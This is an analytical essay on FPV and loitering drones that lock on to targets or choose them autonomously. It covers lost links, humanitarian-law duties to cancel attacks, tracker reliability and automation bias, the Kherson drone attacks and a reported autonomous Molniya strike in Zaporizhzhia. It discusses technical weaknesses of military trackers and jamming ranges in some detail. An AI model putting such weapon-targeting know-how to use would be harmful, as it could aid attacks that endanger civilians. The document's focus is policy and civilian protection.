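Article 36 argues that people have less control over a weapon the longer it operates alone and the larger the area it covers, because their judgement of the target and its surroundings goes out of date. The group accepts that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land.

To give an idea of the scale, this example uses the lock ranges of 1 km and 2 km that CSIS reports, and the 300 metres that earlier software achieved. It assumes that the drone flies at 25 metres per second and that a person nearby walks at 1.4 metres per second. The last column uses the Lancet's 40 minutes of endurance and makes the extreme assumption that nobody looks at the target area after launch.

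| | Lock at 300 m | Lock at 1 km | Lock at 2 km | Lancet, full endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Distance a person walks | 17 m | 56 m | 112 m | 3.4 km |
| Area they could have come from | 890 m² | 9,900 m² | 39,400 m² | 35 km² |

The bottom row gives the area of the circle within which a person could walk to the point of impact between lock-on and impact. Because the area grows with the square of the time, locking on at 2 km instead of 300 metres makes it 44 times larger.

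A pilot with a working link can keep watching after the lock, which shortens the time the drone flies unsupervised. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot locks on at 1 km and the link fails at 300 metres, the drone is unsupervised for 12 seconds instead of 40. Stronger jammers or low ground can cut the link much earlier.

The table also assumes that the target stands still. If it drives directly away from the drone, the time to impact is

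$$t = \frac{d}{v_D - v_T}$$

where $d$ is the distance at lock and $v_D$ and $v_T$ are the speeds of the drone and the target. A drone that locks on at 1 km to a truck fleeing at 60 km/h needs two minutes to catch it. By then the truck has driven 2 km, perhaps from open fields into a village. CSIS points out that chasing a target from behind gives a human pilot more time to correct the drone's course. Without a link, the extra time only makes the pilot's last look at the scene more out of date.

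Locking on from further away also gives the operator a less detailed view. If a cheap camera spreads 700 pixels across a 90-degree field of view, each pixel covers almost 3 metres at 1 km, so a person standing beside a truck is practically invisible. Better cameras and zoom lenses help, but they cost more.

### Limits that hold without the operator

Autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx ship-defence gun have drawn relatively few objections. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) give three reasons in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. These weapons stay in one position, their users are beside them and can notice changes, and they fire at simple targets such as incoming missiles. A locked FPV drone has none of these advantages, except perhaps a simple target when it attacks a tank in the open.

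The drone's one firm limit is that it can strike only once. Article 36 worries about a machine that goes from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, which a drone that destroys itself on its first target can't do. Its warhead is also small compared with an artillery shell. The limits on time and area are looser, and may be set only by how long and how far the drone can fly on its battery. ZIR's makers told CSIS that their module operates autonomously up to 3 km away, a distance that a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers in two minutes.

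Kayser and Pletsch want users to be able to limit an attack's duration, area and types of target. They note that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others come with several preset modes. Setting limits each time forces users to think about what the mission needs. A VGI-9 pilot already has to enter a PIN before each mission, so requiring a maximum chase time as well would be a small step.

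Limiting the type of target is harder. A patch tracker can't do it. Recognition software such as ZIR's could block attacks on civilian cars, but its makers could also use its ability to recognize those cars to target them.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the organisation wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and a weapon that looks for trucks of that shape may hit fleeing civilians instead. The ICRC also says that "locking on" to a target defined in advance doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous, so its proposed limits don't formally apply to an FPV drone that only follows a target its pilot marked. Much of the reasoning doesn't apply either, because a pilot who marks a truck has judged that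 particular truck. The reasoning becomes relevant again if the software loses the truck and has to pick it out from similar ones.

### Calling off an attack after the link fails

The first Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In the ICRC's reading, attackers must do everything feasible to fulfil this duty, meaning everything practically possible given military and humanitarian considerations.

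Critics can argue that a lock module fails this test by design, since its main use is after link loss. A scout drone overhead may still have a working link, so the crew could see a bus pull up beside the truck and be unable to stop the attack. States addressed a similar concern in the Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines, which banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control. A lock module does roughly the opposite, because it keeps the weapon dangerous when it would otherwise probably have missed.

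Defenders reply that operators also cannot recall a shell, or many types of homing missile, and that the unsupervised time is short. A shell fired at long range may fly for a minute or more, longer than a drone flies after locking on to a stationary target 1 km away. Even Article 36 says only that some capacity for timely intervention "may be necessary" for systems that operate over a longer period. The main actors disagree on whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation, according to Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

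The comparison with a shell works well for a stationary target, because the crew can check one place and know the weapon is going there. It works less well for a moving truck, because the driver's route determines where the warhead explodes. Homing missiles also follow their targets, but armies mostly fire them at aircraft, ships and tanks, which are less likely than a truck to stop at a crowded market.

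The lock module worsens an existing limit on the pilot's power to stop the drone. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the problems that FPV pilots face. That is probably a bad case, but with a two-second delay and one more second to react, a drone at 25 metres per second flies 75 metres before the pilot's command takes effect. With that delay, the pilot couldn't stop an ordinary FPV drone in its last three seconds, even if the link never dropped. With a lock module, losing the link 300 metres from the target extends this period to 12 seconds, and losing it at 1 km extends it to 40.

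Whether the module increases the danger to civilians depends on what the army would have done otherwise. If it would have sent an ordinary radio-controlled drone, jamming would often have ended the attack, so the module lets more unsupervised attacks go ahead. Jamming is a poor safeguard, though, because an armed drone that loses its signal may come down anywhere. If the army would have shelled the truck instead, a drone with a small warhead and a pilot who has just seen the target may well be safer for people nearby.

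The ICRC makes a similar comparison part of the legal test. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that lets a human intervene and so reduces civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require that weapon. The ICRC is writing about autonomous weapons, but the duty to choose weapons carefully applies to all weapons. Fibre-optic models are an obvious alternative to these drones. A unit that has both kinds would find it hard to justify sending a locked radio drone after a truck in a village street, but much easier in an empty field, or in woodland where the cable would probably snag.

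### Aborts, timeouts and self-destruction

Operators can reportedly override the software while the link works, but CSIS's detailed descriptions of VGI-9, ZIR and The Fourth Law's module mention no timeout, automatic break-off or self-destruct function. Some modules may have them anyway. Makers have little reason to advertise a function that ends attacks early, and some reason to hide it from the enemy.

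Some older loitering munitions offer more ways to stop an attack, according to published descriptions. Bode and Watts report that the operator of the Israeli Harop can abort an attack and then attack again with the same weapon. This requires a working link. The Harpy can break off by itself and return to circling if the enemy radar it is homing in on switches off. This prevents it from diving without a signal to follow, but also leaves an armed weapon searching for another radar.

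The simplest safeguard for a lock module would be a timer. If the software ended the attack 60 seconds after lock-on, a drone that locked on at 1 km could still reach a stationary target with 20 seconds to spare. The drone would not catch a truck driving away faster than 30 km/h, which an army would consider a drawback. But a fast truck on a long road is also the target most likely to lead the drone somewhere the pilot never checked. Crews could set a longer limit over empty country.

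The drone also needs a way to end the attack when the time runs out. It could explode in the air, dive into open ground or disarm itself and land, but all of these can go wrong, and the first two could hurt someone below. The ICRC says autonomous weapons that don't allow their users to intervene must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves, with self-deactivation as a backup. The Convention on Cluster Munitions set a precedent by exempting certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single target and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. For an FPV drone, self-deactivation would matter most after a miss, when the charge may lie unexploded in a field.

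None of these devices can replace a person who calls off an attack. A timer ends a long chase, but it can't stop the attack because a bus has arrived after ten seconds. The ICRC likewise holds that such technical features don't in themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

### Attacks on people and in towns

A tank almost always remains a lawful target for another 40 seconds, but the ICRC stresses that a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. Surrender has no single agreed sign, and states disagree even about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. An ordinary patch tracker doesn't respond to raised hands, and once the video fails, the pilot can't see them.

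This is one reason why the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An FPV drone locked on to a soldier the pilot chose falls outside that proposal, but the concern about surrender still applies while nobody is watching. A shell can also kill soldiers who have just put up their hands, so a locked attack on a soldier isn't unlawful just because the soldier might surrender. But that possibility is a good reason to accept less unsupervised time in attacks on people than in attacks on tanks.

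Makers of loitering munitions have moved the other way. In an article for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts write that of the 24 weapons they examined, 14 have target profiles for attacking people and 18 are advertised for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours. These figures come mostly from company advertising.

Bode and Watts recommend that states keep direct, real-time human control over specific targeting decisions. They would also prohibit autonomous targeting of people and bar the use in populated areas of loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons. The ICRC would set a stricter limit on location, allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

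A rough calculation supports this emphasis on surroundings. Suppose 300 people per square kilometre are outdoors in a town and three in farmland near the front. If a drone in the town locks on to a target 300 metres away, on average about 0.27 people are close enough to walk to the point of impact before the drone hits. If it locks on from 2 km away over the farmland, the average is 0.12, although the drone flies almost seven times as long. Few of those people would walk towards the target, and the calculation leaves out anyone indoors. Even so, banning use of the lock in inhabited streets would probably protect more civilians than shortening the lock range slightly. The ban would need no new software, but commanders would have to enforce it.

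### Kherson, where operators could have stopped

All of this assumes that people who can stop an attack on civilians want to, but many Russian drone operators in Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, did not. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined attacks from July 2024 onwards in the city and 16 other localities along more than 100 km of the Dnipro's right bank. The Commission interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and established where 124 of the videos were filmed. According to official Ukrainian sources, the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians by May 2025 and injured hundreds more.

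Most of the drones were modified commercial models that dropped explosives and could fly back for reuse. Operators only occasionally used drones that explode on impact. The Commission doesn't describe software that attacked without an operator. The operators watched live video, usually in daylight, and the people they saw were visibly civilian. One woman was walking her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, and explosives landed on either side of her. In some attacks on cars, the operators waited until the vehicle had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors.

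The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes by deliberately attacking civilians, and murder as a crime against humanity. In May it wrote that the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer of the population, and by October it had concluded that they did, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025). Human Rights Watch, which also investigated the attacks, describes residents who listen constantly for drones and look for trees to hide under. Russia said that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the province too. The Commission couldn't corroborate this because the Russian authorities didn't cooperate.

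These drones would score almost perfectly on the ability to stop an attack. Each had a working link, a clear picture and an operator with time to think, who could have flown it home. A locked FPV drone without a link would score much lower, even though its pilot may have marked a tank in an empty field. The power to stop an attack gives a careful operator the chance to avoid harm, but an operator who intends the harm can use the same time and video to aim better.

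The power to abort an attack may still protect civilians, but the evidence doesn't show how often pilots on either side see a civilian and turn away. Much of it is footage that Russian Telegram channels posted to spread fear, and those channels had no reason to publish attacks that an operator broke off.

Recognition software would not have protected people in Kherson either. In principle, a module that can identify a civilian car could block an attack on it, which might help a pilot who has made an honest mistake. But the channels linked to these units announced that "any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target". A unit with that policy would turn the block off or use the software to find cars.

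## Whether operators can predict what the software will do

An operator who can't stop a drone after it locks onto a target has to decide beforehand whether to trust it. To do that, the operator needs some idea of how the software will behave with a particular truck, in particular light, with trees in the way. A good hit rate isn't enough, because a module can work well on average and still do something the operator didn't expect.

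### Reliable, predictable, understood

*Reliability* is how often the software does its job under given conditions. *Predictability* is how well a particular person can foresee what it will do in a particular case, including how it will fail. *Understanding* is knowing enough about how it works to explain what it did and reason about untried situations. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, also lists these as separate dimensions.

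Reliability, predictability and understanding do not always occur together. An autopilot that holds its last course after link loss is entirely predictable, but it will miss most moving trucks. A pilot who has watched a hundred target locks may know that the module loses vehicles in shadow without knowing why. The engineer who trained the network may understand it better than anyone and still be unable to predict how it will respond to a truck under a fishing net.

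If a module hits 95% of its targets on open road and 50% near trees, and two-thirds of its attacks are on open road, its overall hit rate is 80%. A pilot who knows only that figure expects the same odds on every attack, while one who knows that the module does worse near trees can leave the lock off there. The software is equally reliable for both pilots, but more predictable for the second.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that meaningful human control requires operators to *know* that a system is reliable and suits the context. A soldier who correctly takes someone for a civilian, on evidence that would fit a fighter equally well, is right by luck and doesn't know it. By the same standard, a successful strike is weak evidence of control if the pilot would have locked on just as confidently in conditions where the lock usually fails.

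Devitt also imagines a drone that normally checks a target using its camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the camera left, there may no longer be sufficient grounds to attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A lock module continues the attack anyway. This is defensible if the pilot established the grounds before the link failed and the software only has to keep tracking the target, so the justification depends heavily on how well it tracks.

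### How tracking and recognition go wrong

Many trackers update their stored picture of the target as it turns or grows larger in view, and this can make them drift. If the tracking box sits slightly off a truck, the stored picture includes some of the hedge behind it. The next match then shifts a little towards the hedge, and after enough frames the drone is flying at the hedge. The Lancet that turned from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris may have drifted this way. A tracker that never updates its picture avoids this kind of drift, but it may lose a truck whose appearance changes as the drone approaches.

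The box can also jump from the target to a similar object, even if both stay in sight. For example, two trucks passing close together may both match the stored picture. Small targets make this worse because a few pixels contain little to distinguish one truck from another.

A confidence score catches some of these errors. In *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026) built a tracking system that updates its stored picture only when confidence is high. When confidence drops, the system ignores the tracker and estimates the target's position from its earlier motion. But they concede that the system can still fail when the tracker is wrong and its confidence is high, a problem they consider common to all visual trackers. A pilot whose screen shows the confidence score could therefore see a high score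 while the system follows the wrong truck.

Recognition software fails differently. It can label a wooden howitzer as a real one, or miss a real one under a camouflage net, because its training images contained nothing similar. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. According to CSIS, fog, snow, darkness and dense streets cause difficulty, and decoys confuse both algorithms and human operators. If the pilot has already marked a decoy, the drone will hit it even if the tracker works perfectly.

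Pilots can anticipate some of these errors because they can see a second truck or a line of trees before they lock on. It is much harder for them to foresee that a model trained mostly on summer footage will make mistakes with a vehicle in snow, unless someone has told them what the footage contained.

### What a benchmark can tell a pilot

Researchers measure tracking errors on public sets of videos in which people have marked the target's true position. *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such set, filmed from drones chasing other drones, and tests 50 trackers on it. The set has 1,810 videos and about 1.05 million frames. The average video lasts about 20 seconds, roughly the time a drone takes to fly its last 500 metres at 25 metres per second.

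*Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) tests a newer tracker on the same videos. When a similar object or background was near the target, the new tracker scored 41.32%, about three points more than the tracker Zhang and colleagues developed. The score is roughly the average overlap between the software's box and the correct one, so 100% would be perfect. The new tracker improved least on small objects.

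The 41% average is not the probability of hitting the right truck, because a box that covers only half of a truck may still guide the drone into it, and the same average could come from a tracker that follows some targets almost perfectly and loses others immediately. The benchmark's targets are also aircraft, which move faster and more erratically than trucks. In a real attack, the target grows in the picture as the drone approaches, which should help the tracker. But no enemy tries to fool the software in the benchmark, and the trackers come from research groups, not from the makers of lock modules.

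A tracker's performance also depends on computing speed. Borne and colleagues tested a tracker called OSTrack on UAV123, an older set of videos filmed from drones. When it could process every frame without delay, it kept its box sufficiently on the target in 82.8% of frames. At ten updates per second, the speed they measured on a small Nvidia computer, this fell to 63.9%. The share of a video that passed before the tracker first lost its target fell from 79.5% to 56.2%. On another set of drone videos, the same slowdown reduced success by less than two percentage points. Because the effect differed so much between two sets of drone videos, these results are unlikely to predict how a tracker would perform on a road in Donetsk.

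Performance also depends heavily on the choice of software. *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning entry in a contest to track small birds from drones scored 50.59, about five times the organisers' own baseline. A pilot who knows one module well may therefore know little about how another will behave.

### Half an hour of training

CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying used to take extensive practice. One of its sources was an instructor of Ukrainian military drone pilots. The makers of the ZIR module say that operators can learn the basics of targeting in a day and improve with practice. They supply written and video instructions, work with drone schools and collect feedback from new pilots about problems.

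Short training can be adequate. A patch tracker follows whatever looks most like the marked patch, so the operator should avoid locking on when a similar vehicle is next to the target or when the target is about to pass behind something, and should get close enough to see what they are marking. A soldier can learn these rules in half an hour, and an experienced FPV pilot will have worked out some of them already. Drivers similarly use anti-lock brakes safely without knowing how the controller works.

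But half an hour may be only enough to teach the button. Suppose the lock fails once in 20 attempts and a trainee makes ten practice locks. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so six trainees in ten would finish the course never having seen the lock fail. If failures happen mainly near trees or in traffic and the training ground is an empty field, almost none of the trainees would see one.

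Experience at the front doesn't fully make up for this, because the pilot's video often breaks up before impact. A pilot may log a miss without learning whether the drone hit a hedge, ran out of battery or followed another truck. Unless a scout drone films the strike and the pilot sees the footage, a pilot can fly hundreds of attacks and learn little about how the lock fails. Instructors could save this footage and spend ten minutes of the course on it. CSIS doesn't say how much of the training deals with failures.

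Ukrainian firms' approach to building models has a similar advantage and drawback. According to CSIS, they use small datasets to train small models that run on cheap chips and that developers can quickly retrain. Some of the training images come from a company's own combat footage and others from social media. A Ukrainian defence ministry team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. In *CST Anti-UAV* (2025), a benchmark of thermal videos of tiny drones, every tracker tested also did substantially better in complex scenes after training on matching footage.

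A specialised model can be very predictable for a pilot who knows its speciality, for example that this version was trained on plenty of tanks in open steppe and hardly any in towns. Frequent retraining makes that knowledge go out of date. The ministry team tests models on a separate set of images that includes tanks that are camouflaged, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. A one-page summary of those results would probably help a pilot more than an explanation of neural networks. CSIS concludes that modern AI systems may be smaller and faster to train but remain black boxes whose behaviour in combat is unpredictable.

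### Do operators check the machine?

Even a pilot who knows the software's limits may accept its suggestions without checking them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*. Both errors matter mainly for modules that draw boxes around possible targets, since a simple tracker doesn't suggest targets.

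*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for this purpose. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

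In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets may have done better because of their military training, but they also knew more about AI and were better at the task to begin with.

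Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This probably overstates the aversion. The cadets' percentages come from 516 trials, which is close to the total number of trials with AI advice you would expect: 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with advice in four rounds out of nine, gives about 524. So the count seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

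Other studies differ on whether people more often trust AI too much or too little. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and they reversed their judgements when an AI adviser disagreed at random. *Black Box Warfare* (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*) found aversion to AI in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. One of the researchers explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

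The Israeli result, which compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, is reassuring about soldiers' attitudes, but soldiers could be warier of the machine and still miss most of its mistakes. The cadet experiment measured mistakes directly, with time limits close to the six seconds in which one Ukrainian pilot confirmed a target. Its results suggest that trained people under mild time pressure catch most wrong advice when the evidence is in plain view.

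A pilot at the front often lacks that view. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because participants couldn't check the advice with one of the identifying features hidden. A pilot looking at a box around three grey pixels is in a similar position. The software's advice at the front is also presumably right much more than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Pilots may therefore check a more accurate module less, which makes them less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

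The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm has sounded. These are the more likely errors after lock-on. If the box slips to another truck while the link still works, the screen may look normal, and the pilot has to notice the change within a few seconds without an alarm.

Nobody in these studies was exhausted or in danger. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece, argues that overloaded operators may rubber-stamp what the software proposes, and recommends treating approval rates near 100% as a warning. That is sensible, though a 98% approval rate is fine if 98% of the boxes are right. Stress can also lead operators to reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

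What soldiers are told about a system's testing also seems to influence them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a maker's exaggerated hit rate could have the same effect. Asking pilots how much they trust a module won't reliably show how much they will use it, either. In a simulator study of 17 military aviators, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory (USAARL) found that stated trust was not enough to predict how much they used the automation.

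### Is the lock more accurate than a tired pilot?

Defenders of terminal guidance can reply that this is the wrong standard, because pilots are unpredictable too. They get tired, their hands shake, and their video can lag. A tracker has none of these problems. If a tracker with a steady lock hits the intended truck more often than a pilot does, it carries out the pilot's decision better, even if nobody can explain its occasional errors.

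This is a strong argument, and the higher success rates that CSIS reported support part of it. But those rates don't separate drones that hit nothing from drones that hit the wrong thing. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Per 100 launches | Manual flight | With lock |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the intended object | 15 | 75 |
| Hits another object | 1 | 3 |
| Hits nothing | 84 | 22 |

The lock causes three times as many wrong hits per launch. Hitting 75 intended targets by hand, however, would take 500 launches and cause five wrong hits, compared with three using the lock. Commanders decide whether to stop once the intended targets are hit, in which case the lock reduces wrong hits, or to launch as many drones as before, in which case it increases them.

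An army could test the claim quite easily by switching the lock on for a random half of comparable attacks and counting every launch. The attack drone would save an image of the marked object, and a scout drone would film what the attack drone hit. Analysts would then compare results for fresh and tired pilots, with and without lookalikes or trees nearby.

The numbers needed are manageable. If $n$ attacks produce no hit on a wrong object, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

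$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that fewer than one attack in 200 goes wrong would therefore take about 600 filmed attacks with the same software version, none of which went wrong. That is a tiny fraction of the strikes Ukraine claims in a month. Filming enough attacks near trees and traffic would be harder, and 600 attacks on lone tanks in fields would be little help in predicting what the software would do on a village road.

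The same trial could measure predictability if pilots recorded, just before locking on, whether they expected the drone to hit the marked object. If 95% of the attacks they expected to succeed did so, compared with only 50% of those they doubted, the pilots could predict the module's hits and misses fairly well. If both groups succeeded 80% of the time, they couldn't, even if the module had a higher hit rate than every pilot in the unit.

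## Drones that choose their own target, and who answers for them

A pilot who marks a truck can say before the attack what the drone is supposed to hit. On some newer drones, a person instead sets a place and a class of object, such as a stretch of road and "truck", and the software picks the object to attack. Ukrainian officials say a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

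### From one object to a class of objects

The technical step from following a marked target to choosing one is small. Detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer than following a marked one, according to a November 2026 study of Russian autonomous weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN. Nvidia's Jetson Orin module is powerful enough and, though more expensive, just as easy to buy. On a drone with this module, the operator's confirmation may be the only human step left, and the army can remove it without new hardware or software.

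Armies have good military reasons to remove the operator. A drone that needs no operator has no radio link to an operator that an enemy could jam. It can also hunt moving targets far behind the front without a satellite network or a chain of relays. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, adds that such a drone doesn't need a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets themselves.

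The attacker gives up the human look at the object, and this matters more than the software's accuracy figures suggest. Suppose there are $N_T$ real targets in the search area and $N_O$ other objects. The software recognises a real target with probability $s$ and mistakes any other object for one with probability $f$. The share of its matches that are right is then about

$$\frac{N_T\,s}{N_T\,s + N_O\,f}$$

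Software that seems very accurate can still produce mostly false matches when the search area contains many other objects. Suppose there is one real target, which the software recognizes with probability $s = 0.9$, and it mistakes each other object for a target with probability $f = 0.01$. Only 31% of its matches are right among 200 other objects, compared with 82% among 20. A pilot who marks a truck in plain view largely removes this problem, because the software doesn't have to find the truck among everything else. Without the pilot, the share of correct matches depends heavily on how tightly someone has drawn the search area.

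### The strike on 6 July

Zaporizhzhia lies about 14 km from the front. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the type at "garage" level before the Russian state paid for mass production, according to CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

Kramer reported the strike for The New York Times, using accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said the Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the software was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

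According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get round an apartment building before it could reach the station, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and fatally wounded Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had warned on Facebook on 3 July that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. In the same post, which the news site Ділова столиця reported that day, he added that a drone detector no longer saves you. Many portable detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, so they cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing.

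Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, told CNN that Russian drones hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. It isn't clear how many of those drones were autonomous. Local air defence officials told the Times that Russia had concentrated its tests of autonomous drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they didn't know why.

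### What investigators found, and in which drone

Some of the evidence came from drones other than the one that killed three people, though news reports often describe it as if it all came from that one. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other Molniyas, which had failed to explode and were largely intact.

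| Finding | Fatal drone | Other Molniyas | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Reported | Reported, including before 6 July | Ukrainian investigators |
| Jetson Orin computer | Reported | Photographed in two | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia identified the two photographed modules |
| Stored terrain images | Reported | Not reported separately | Ukrainian officials |
| Readable code with target classes | Reported | Not reported separately | Ukrainian officials |
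| Propane tanks as the intended target | Inferred | Inferred | Nobody directly |

The terrain images and the code came from "the Nvidia chip in the Zaporizhzhia attack", in Kramer's words, which most naturally means the chip in the fatal drone. Investigators can sometimes read a memory chip after an explosion, but they may instead have read a module from one of the intact drones and assumed that the fatal drone ran the same software. That assumption could be wrong, because the software changes often.

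The missing antenna proves only that nobody was steering the drone by radio. As DroneXL notes, a drone without an antenna could be flying to stored coordinates, which autopilots have done for decades. The air defence officers also knew that the drone had come in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, but stored coordinates would also explain the lack of transmissions.

A drone flying to coordinates can use a Jetson to compare the ground below with stored images and so find its way when satellite navigation is jammed, and the stored terrain images suggest that this one did. DroneXL's reply that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson is therefore not quite right. But according to Molfar and AIN, navigation by camera needs only a much smaller computer, and some Molniyas carry one, a module called Susanin. Russian engineers who fit the more expensive Jetson instead probably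 want target recognition as well.

The code is therefore the most important evidence. If it listed propane tanks as objects to attack, the drone had software for choosing a target. But fewer outsiders have been able to check the code than any of the other evidence. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian "killer robots" and in stricter controls on chip exports, but the officials' account is specific, and independent experts could test it quite easily if they received a copy of the memory. Most of the later articles, including those in DroneXL and Meduza, rely on Kramer's reporting, so they add little independent confirmation.

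Even if the code is exactly as the officials describe it, it doesn't show that the software had selected a target before the drone crashed. The drone hit the wall on its way to the station. It may have been diving at a tank it had recognised, or it may still have been navigating, in which case an older drone with stored coordinates could have killed the same people in the same way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system causing civilian deaths. The evidence supports that wording better than it supports headlines saying that the drone chose its target and killed three people.

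### The V2U, the Bumblebee and Ukraine's tests

Russia had already tried self-targeting on another drone, the V2U. When Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart in 2025, it found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, according to DroneXL. In its study of Russia, CSIS concludes from Ukrainian technical analysis that the V2U has no parts for an operator's link and has enough computing power to recognise targets and decide what to attack. Observers have also seen V2Us fly in groups and coordinate by visual markings, which would let them stay together without radio.

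CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Both this and Bondar's claim about the first documented deaths can be true, because "casualties" includes the wounded, and a death can occur without anyone documenting which software caused it.

The V2U, like the Lancet, should get more than one grade. DroneXL reports that on some flights a human picked the target and the software only finished the attack, while on others the software selected the target. Tests of self-targeting Molniyas began in May 2026. Beskrestnov said that Russia was using the V2U platform to train its neural network, so the Molniya may have inherited software from the V2U. This would be worrying because Russia builds the Molniya cheaply and in large numbers.

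Articles about these drones often mention the Bumblebee, which Ukrainian units fly, but it probably belongs with the lock modules. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says such drones resist jamming and can attack "without human intervention at the final stage". Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) likewise says the drones sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. Neither establishes that the software picks the target. Kramer's August article, which covers both armies, says AI in the earlier models took over only after a remote pilot had selected a target.

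Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. In SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, describes a single test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew several kilometres to a set area, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software found and attacked targets. Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* (2026) reports that there was no live video and that later reconnaissance found a truck destroyed and "a couple" of Russian soldiers dead.

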